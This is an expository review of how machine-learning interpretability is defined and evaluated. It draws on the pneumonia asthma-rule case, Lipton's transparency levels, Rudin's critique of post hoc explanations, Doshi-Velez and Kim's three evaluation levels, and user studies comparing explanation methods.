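# Defining and measuring interpretability, and whether explaining model errors is harder than detecting them

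## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how or why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program fits to examples. Some of these functions are short enough to read. Others, especially neural networks, have millions or even hundreds of billions of parameters, and their builders often cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1990s but have not agreed on what would count as a solution.

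### The asthma rule

A medical project from the mid-1990s shows why people might want more than accuracy from a model. Researchers trained several kinds of model to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; guessing scores 0.5.) But the researchers refused to try the networks on patients.

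The reason came from a less accurate system in the same study, which learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

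Measuring accuracy on the test patients could not reveal this fault, because they came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. A low risk score for asthmatics was therefore correct for them too. The low score becomes an error when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care, because an asthmatic sent home loses the treatment that kept earlier asthmatics alive. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails in use.

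The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthmatics, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The team had inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a weaker learner had picked it up from the same data; nobody had found it in the networks themselves. They used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern as a single weight that a person could find and change.

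Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model that adds up one curve per patient feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, g is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score, and each f is a curve or heat map that a doctor can look at. On data from 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model gave up little accuracy, if any. It showed the asthma effect again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues could see that these effects were odd but could not yet explain them. They suspected the same cause as for asthma, earlier or more aggressive care, but left it to further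 investigation.

### Models, and ways of explaining them

In this field, a prediction is any output that a model gives for an input, whether or not it concerns the future. It can be a probability of death, a label for a photograph, or the next word of a text. A neural network computes its predictions in layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a number, called its activation. Each step is easy to understand, but the whole network is hard to understand because there are so many steps and because a training procedure chose the weights, so no designer can say what each one is for.

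*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a central divide between two responses. Developers can build an inherently interpretable model, whose form a person can follow from the start, like the rule learner or the sum of curves. Or they can train a "black box", which nobody can follow, and then produce a post hoc explanation of what it does.

Many post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to one output. A saliency map displays these scores as highlights on an image. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how the method LIME computes them. LIME takes an input, such as a photograph, and makes many copies with different patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear equation to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original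 photograph. The coefficients of that equation are the scores. In one case, they showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Other methods work on the activations inside a network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They test such claims by ablation, replacing a component's activation with a neutral or substitute value to see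 how the output changes.

Work of this last kind is called mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by the explanations it produces, which must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes through a mechanism, and be open to refutation. An explanation can convince people without meeting this demanding standard, which is why *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) strongly emphasizes faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own logic.

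### When does anyone need an explanation?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". They adapted the wording from a dictionary and admitted that explanation still had no formal definition. Their stronger contribution is an argument about when interpretability matters.

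To train a model, someone has to write the goal down as a quantity to optimise. If that quantity captures everything people care about, measuring it is enough. If it leaves something out, a good score says nothing about the omission. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness in the formalisation of the problem, and they argue that the need for interpretability comes from it. They keep it apart from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can state by how much and reason with the figure, whereas incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. They give five kinds of case:

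- Scientific understanding. The goal is knowledge, and no one has a complete statement of what knowledge is.
- Safety. No one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so no one can test them all.
- Ethics. A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and designers may not think of a particular bias until it appears.
- Mismatched objectives. The model optimises a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
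- Multi-objective trade-offs. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and predictive quality, compete in ways that no one fully knows.

The asthma rule is an example of mismatched objectives. The networks learned to predict death among patients who had received whatever care their doctors chose, but the hospital wanted to know who would die without admission.

Where there is no such gap, Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for an explanation. They name two situations: unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real applications, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The requirement of validation in real applications matters because the pneumonia networks had passed a test on stored records, and a hospital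 that took this for validation would have exempted the model that most needed inspection. The exemption also depends on somebody judging that the formalisation has no serious gap, and that person cannot consider a gap that no one has thought of.

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly assumed they would know interpretability when they saw it. They proposed three levels of evaluation, ranging from experiments with experts doing their real work to formal measures that involve no people.

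### Transparency and post hoc interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what models are trained to optimise and what matters when they are deployed. He doubted that the term had a single meaning. Researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and they wanted interpretability for reasons ranging from trust to causal discovery to fairness. He therefore split the concept into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else one can learn from it.

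Transparency has three levels. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton noted that this definition combines two measures, the total size of the model and the amount of computation for one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of questions, can grow much faster in total size than in the number of questions needed for one prediction. He granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity covers only a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is therefore inherently interpretable. A deep tree or a linear equation with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) also does not rank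 the types in general.

Decomposability is transparency of a model's parts, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The inputs must make sense, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features. A part that seems easy to interpret can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

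Algorithmic transparency, the third level, concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but we have no such guarantee for deep learning.

Later papers kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts a model as algorithmically transparent if one can understand the procedure by which it generates an output, such as finding the most similar stored case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study that still calls interpretability ill-defined, also uses the term for the process from input to output. Lipton had applied it to training rather than prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) makes the levels nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically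 transparent, which Lipton does not claim.

Post hoc interpretability covers explanations in words, visualisations, and comparisons with similar cases. Lipton did not dismiss it, since people explain their own decisions this way. Human brains have none of his three forms of transparency, so anyone who calls human decision-makers interpretable is using the post hoc sense.

### Knowledge about the world

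In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as the use of models "for the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". On this view, the aim is often to understand the domain rather than the model, so a model of pneumonia deaths is a way to learn about pneumonia patients. Beisbart and Räz (2022) note in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, that this differs, at least at first sight, from the more common demand that people understand how a system operates.

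Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. An average score may not be enough to measure it, because errors can be concentrated in one class of cases. The predictions should also remain stable under small changes to the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want different insights from the same genomics model.

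The first two criteria distinguish errors in how a model represents the world from errors in how an explanation represents the model. Inherently interpretable models keep explanation errors small but may increase model errors when the data are complicated. Post hoc methods don't change the model's predictions, but they struggle to explain the model accurately. Which kind of error matters more depends on the task, and Murdoch and colleagues suggest that someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy.

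The asthma rule does surprisingly well here. It described a real relationship in the records, it matched exactly what the rule learner had learned, and doctors found it informative. Murdoch and colleagues can accept this because they separate interpretation from causal inference. In their account, interpretable machine learning generally yields associations, and establishing what would happen if someone changed a variable, as the hospital proposed to do with patients' care, takes further work.

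### Should high-stakes models explain themselves?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post hoc explanations of black box models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. She thinks no single definition of interpretability is possible because the requirements vary by domain, but an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, such as having few terms or a predicted risk that can only rise with age. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

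Rudin first argues that a readable model need not predict worse, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and she calls many researchers' belief that it must a myth. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes matches its accuracy. Such a long form also makes data-entry errors likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

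Faithfulness is another problem for post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be an equally good model, and no one would need the black box. So every post hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even when an explanation matches the predictions, it can be wrong about the reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and Rudin argues that COMPAS may well use only those. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one picture of a dog are nearly identical.

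*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports her proposed rule that a black box may be used for such decisions only if the deployer can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the same paper, black boxes would probably meet this condition rarely, if ever.

Defenders of post hoc methods argue that an inexact explanation can still be useful. Fleisher grants that an explanation model computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs, but he compares it to the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. The law is false and fails outside certain conditions, yet students who learn it still understand something about gases. LIME simplifies in a similar way when it greys out the parts of an image that made little difference to the output. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also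 thinks the field is broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that people rely on human experts whose explanations often do not match the process behind their judgements. They cite gains in doctors' accuracy with saliency maps, but also report studies in which explanations made people defer more to the machine or perform worse.

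The gas law comparison is a better reply to Rudin's first complaint than to her second. Physicists know roughly when the law holds, and the law includes a real cause of the gas's behaviour. An explanation of COMPAS that cites race when the tool uses age identifies the wrong cause, so it can't be defended as an idealisation. Fleisher's defence therefore applies only to explanations that pick out features that affect the output, and whether a given explanation does so has to be tested.

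Rudin's alternative has limits too. She concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define, and Fleisher notes that many developers see the same advantage in translation. A readable form also doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable to people than black boxes. Rudin's case is strong for courtroom predictions based on age and priors, but it offers much less to someone who must work with a large language model, since no one has a three-rule substitute for it.

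### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the term has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can say whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the process behind it, or the justification for it. Someone can understand one of these without understanding the others. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

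Krishnan's second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to other ends. People want to justify a decision, prevent discrimination, or resolve a conflict between a doctor's judgment and a machine's output, and they can often pursue those aims directly. For example, a good record of reliability may justify accepting an output that no one can explain. Krishnan does not argue for abandoning the concept, but she argues that researchers who treat interpretability as the problem overlook solutions that involve no interpretation.

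Fleisher answers the first argument by defining a model as interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that stakeholder can understand it to a sufficient degree. On this account, understanding why something happened means grasping information about its causes well enough to use it. This gives the word content, but it makes interpretability depend on who the stakeholder is and how much understanding counts as sufficient. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, instead distinguish interpretation from explanation. They hold that neural networks are already explainable, since a full causal account of a network is an explanation, and that interpretation is the further step of making that account easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction stipulative, because computer scientists who try to interpret a network do not usually have an explanation to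 start from.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan is "too quick" on the second argument. They say interpretability may be valuable in itself, and that it may also be a means to many different ends, as money is. The pneumonia project supports them on this point. If someone had suspected the asthma problem, they could have checked the networks' scores for asthmatics without examining how the networks worked, much as Krishnan recommends. But no one suspected it until they read the rule, and a direct test requires knowing what to test for. Her advice looks sound where people can fully state and measure their aim, and Doshi-Velez and Kim would agree that such cases need no explanation.

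### A large tree and a small equation

Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the definition, even for simple models. Suppose a hospital has two models of pneumonia risk. One is a decision tree with 500 nodes, of which about half test a yes-or-no condition about the patient and the rest hold predictions. If the tree is balanced, each prediction takes about eight tests. The other model is linear: risk score = w₀ + w₁ × age + w₂ × respiration rate + w₃ × heart rate.

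| Definition | 500-node tree | Three-variable linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: presentable in understandable terms | Yes for one patient, doubtful for the whole | Yes |
| Lipton: simulatable, by total size | No | Yes |
| Lipton: simulatable, by work per prediction | Yes, if balanced | Yes |
| Lipton: decomposable | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful |
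| Lipton: algorithmically transparent | Depends on the training method | Yes |
| Murdoch and colleagues: descriptive accuracy | High when read directly, lower for any summary | High |
| Murdoch and colleagues: predictive accuracy | Better if risk bends with a variable | Poor if risk bends with a variable |
| Rudin: sparse enough to grasp jointly | No | Yes |

The tree meets some definitions of interpretability and not others, depending on what the reader wants from it. A doctor with one patient can read eight answers and see how the tree reached its prediction. An auditor who wants to know how it treats asthmatics in general has to read about 250 questions, and asthma may come up in thirty places, lowering the risk in some and raising it in others. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once. The doctor's path is close to that limit, but the whole tree is far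 over it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. The usual training method picks one question at a time, in steps anyone can follow, but doesn't guarantee finding the best tree. It is algorithmically transparent if that means having a clear procedure, but not if it requires the kind of proof that Lipton describes for linear models.

The linear model seems to meet nearly every criterion, but a small change to its inputs can alter that. If its three variables are replaced with three anonymous composites of all the hospital's measurements, a person can still do the sum on paper but has no idea what any term means. By Lipton's account, the model is then simulatable but not decomposable. Under the nested scheme of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a model must be decomposable to be simulatable, so this one is neither.

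Of those in the table, only Murdoch and colleagues would fault the equation for its content. In the data of Caruana and colleagues, risk was high at both very low and very high heart rates. A linear term can only rise or fall, so the equation would give a simple but false account of how risk varies with heart rate, while the tree could represent the high risk at both ends. Krishnan would disregard the table and ask whether either model's record justifies its use and whether its errors fall unfairly on some group. A hospital can answer both questions by measurement, without reading either model.

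If asthma replaces respiration rate in the equation, its weight is negative, as it was in the 1990s, and anyone who reads the three weights can see that. The equation is still as simulatable and sparse as before. But it doesn't include intensive care, so a reader who doesn't already know how hospitals treat asthmatics can't learn from the weights why asthma's is negative.

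## How did Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to measure interpretability?

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what a person can understand, so measuring it has to involve people at some point. But experiments with people take time and money, and researchers can't run a hospital trial for every version of a new method. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore described three levels of evaluation, each of which takes less time and money than the one before but is also less realistic. The level a researcher needs depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors has to show that doctors do better with it. If the claim is only that a method finds a more accurate decision tree of a given size, the evaluation can leave people out, provided that earlier experiments have shown that people can read such trees.

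### Three levels of evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task that the system is for, or a shortened version if they have little time. Researchers measure how well the work goes, for example whether the experts catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. They regard success at this level as strong evidence, because the experiment directly tests what the system is for. It is also the most expensive level, and researchers may learn little about other tasks from a result on one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level to researchers with a particular application in mind.

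Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Lay participants cost less than doctors and there are more of them, so samples can be larger. This level suits general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. The difficulty is how to score an explanation when there is no real job for it to improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks:

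- Binary forced choice. People see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation. People see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation. People see an input, an explanation and the model's output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output that the researcher has chosen.

Forced choice measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks, so people can choose an explanation that is unfaithful to the model. The simulation tasks test whether a person can predict the model's output, which is a looser requirement than Lipton's simulatability. Participants' answers are scored against what the model actually outputs, so a participant who predicts a model's wrong diagnosis still gets full marks.

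Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher picks a formal property to stand in for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a tree, and a computer measures it. This costs little and needs no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or the property. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The results depend on how well the property tracks interpretability. For example, they can show that a model with fewer terms is more interpretable only if someone has established that fewer terms help readers. Choosing the property is therefore the hard part, and what remains is an optimisation problem.

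### The pneumonia model at each level

Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which adds up one curve per patient feature. At the functional level, a computer counts the curves and measures accuracy on stored records. The model succeeds if it has a higher AUC than another model of the same form with no more curves, or the same AUC with fewer. The asthma effect would not lower the model's score.

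For the human-grounded test, lay participants study the curves, read a description of a patient, and predict whether the model will give that patient a high risk score. The curves succeed if these participants predict better than others who saw a different explanation of the same model. In the counterfactual version, participants see a high-risk patient and say what change would lower the score. One correct answer may be that the patient would score lower if she had asthma, and a participant can give that answer without noticing that anything is wrong with the model.

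The application-grounded test asks doctors to decide whom to admit. Some see only the model's risk score, while others see the score and the curves. The explanation succeeds if the second group decides better and, in particular, overrides the low scores for asthmatics more often. Without the first group, the hospital couldn't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found that such a group was missing from a study of five anaesthetists who had to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetist study compared a system with explanations to the doctors' unaided judgment, but not to the same system without explanations.

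The hospital also has to decide what counts as a correct admission decision. If it graded the doctors against its own records, a doctor who sent asthmatics home would score as correct, even though the test was supposed to expose that error. The hospital would need a standard other than its records, such as the judgment of a panel of senior doctors who know what care those asthmatics received.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

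Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results on real tasks to determine which simplified tasks and formal properties researchers use. To connect real tasks with these substitutes, they imagined a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. In their example, a cell records how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

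They suggested that researchers could then factorise the table. In the standard form of this technique, a computer gives each task i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each method j a list vⱼ of the same length, k. It chooses the numbers so that

performance(i, j) ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂ + … + uᵢₖvⱼₖ

comes as close as possible to the measured cells. Each of the k positions is a latent dimension, a property that nobody named in advance but that helps to account for which methods suit which tasks. Suppose one dimension came out high for bedside decisions and short rule lists, and low for genomics research and large models. Researchers might guess that it reflected time pressure, and then check.

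Online shops use the same mathematics to predict which products a customer will like from the ratings of other customers. It could also predict which methods are promising for a new task. A table of 20 tasks and 10 methods has 200 cells, but with two dimensions the computer has to estimate only 60 numbers, so researchers could leave many cells empty.

Every cell they did fill would still require an application-grounded experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of real problems, such as clinical cases or loan decisions that may involve discrimination, with experts who had agreed to be hired as evaluators. Meanwhile, they guessed what the dimensions might be, so that cheaper human-grounded experiments could test the guesses. Four of them concern the task:

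- Global or local scope. An astronomer may want to know which features govern galaxy formation in general, while a rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision.
- Area and severity of incompleteness. The gap may lie in the inputs, the costs, the model's structure or elsewhere, and it may be small or large. A person who is curious about self-driving cars needs a different explanation from an engineer with a list of situations in which the car might leave the road.
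- Time constraints. A nurse at the bedside has moments, whereas a scientist may have days.
- User expertise. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

The other guesses are about the method and use the idea of a cognitive chunk, the basic unit of an explanation. A chunk might be a raw measurement, a broader category such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. Methods differ in what form their chunks take, how many they use, whether they build larger chunks from smaller ones, how the chunks combine (for instance, whether risk can only rise with age), and how they present uncertainty. One example patient carries much more information than one blood test, so the limit of about seven items that Rudin cites might not apply equally to both.

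### Do cheap tests predict expensive ones?

The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the level above. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the links between levels as open problems, and later experiments have found those links weak.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a formal score predicts human understanding. They showed 200 people a series of irregular curves, each containing a peak or a valley that determined how a simulated AI classified it. Similar bumps elsewhere made the decisive one hard to find, so a heatmap marked it. For one group the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch, and for the others it overlapped with that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials, participants predicted the AI's answers, which they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

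| Overlap of heatmap with the decisive part | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy fell detectably between 85% and 70% overlap. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The formal score therefore predicts understanding, but only coarsely, which is a problem for researchers who use such scores to rank methods that differ by a few points.

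Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three methods in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, and which one came out best depended on the level of evaluation. Their 166 participants, all with degrees in information or communication technology, looked at saliency maps and estimated how often an image classifier was right. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. But Guided Backpropagation came first on four of seven formal metrics and Grad-CAM on only two. Participants trusted all three methods about equally.

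Some of this disagreement may come from how the maps were displayed. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps over a faint one, and the Guided Backpropagation maps over nothing, although everyone could see the original photograph above the map. The metrics still fall short, because people always see an explanation in some display and the metrics don't account for it.

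Combining metrics may not help either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter the output. Automated metrics matched people's ratings of these explanations only weakly, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve the match. But ratings are opinions, which may be a poor guide to how well people perform with the explanations.

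Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from simplified tasks hold for real ones. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs whether a plate of food exceeded a given percentage of fat and was wrong a quarter of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations.

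In the prediction task, people scored 64% with either type of explanation. But when they had to judge for themselves and the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists. Preferences also reversed. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates, but 63% of those making real judgments preferred the one that listed ingredients. A designer would therefore have chosen the better explanation for catching mistakes by following preferences from the simplified task, but not by following those from the real one.

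Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. The second experiment was also less realistic than a trial with doctors, since the participants were online workers with nothing at stake, though they are plausible users of a nutrition app. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

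Even application-grounded experiments can contradict each other. Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases, and concluded that explanations made them more accurate. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and restored the real fraud rate of 15%. They let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and measured mistakes in money:

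percent dollar regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

On this measure, wrongly blocking a purchase costs the shop some of the expected value of the sale and of the customer's future business, while approving a fraudulent one costs it the goods and a surcharge. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods improved on the model's score alone. Both studies used only three analysts, so we can't conclude much about other people from either. But the two studies gave different values for the same cells of the proposed matrix, so anyone filling it in would first have to specify the conditions of each task in great detail.

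Researchers often simplify the model too, which the three levels don't cover. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single next word, although users receive long passages. They warn that findings from such studies may not transfer to longer text.

### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

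Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Another 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, so about 16 papers in seven years reached the application-grounded level. The share that relied on examples alone fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed around 20%.

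Two later surveys found lower shares, for different reasons.

| Survey | Papers | Tested with people | Examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | 22% | 33% |
| Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | 18,254 found by keyword | 0.7% | Not counted |
| Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position* | 617 from three machine-learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% | Not counted |

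The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". Their list didn't include "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also read the 128 papers that tested explanations with people and found that 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the 128 simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

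Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, and that error rate could considerably change a figure as low as 11%. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The drop from 22% to 11% is therefore not good evidence of a decline. Comparing figures within their sample is more informative. Of the papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so formal tests were about five times as common as tests with people.

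Researchers also apply the top level's label, "application-grounded", loosely. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations and describes its evaluation with three specialists as closest to application-grounded. The evaluation mainly found that the specialists considered the tool useful, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to know whether experts did their work better.

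Nobody seems to have built the matrix, although none of these surveys was designed to look for one. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that researchers still treat the three levels separately. They propose a more modest link between them. Researchers would treat a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis about one task, and use it as a stand-in only after testing it with people who do that task.

The closest thing to the matrix is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It scores 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics across several kinds of model and data, for a total of 7,560 combinations. LATEC uses these metrics in place of real tasks, and they conflict enough to make rankings of the methods unreliable. Factorising the scores could show which metrics tend to agree, but not which methods help a doctor, because no one used the explanations to perform a task.

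## Do explanations help people predict a model and catch its mistakes?

People who work with a model may want to predict its outputs, know when to follow them, and notice when they are wrong. We might expect an explanation that helps with one of these to help with the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by measuring all three in the same people.

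### Pricing apartments with a transparent model

They ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed for every test apartment but one. Any difference between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

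The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model at all. The others practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This yields two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess at that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

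A small simulation error means the participant knows how the model behaves. A small deviation from the model's prediction is good only for some apartments. Ten of the twelve were ordinary, and on those the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they did well to stay close to its predictions. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, and a careful participant should have moved away from its predictions for these two apartments.

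People predicted the model best when it had two features and visible coefficients. But visible coefficients did not always help. The group that saw all eight coefficients had a larger simulation error than the other three groups, including those with hidden coefficients.

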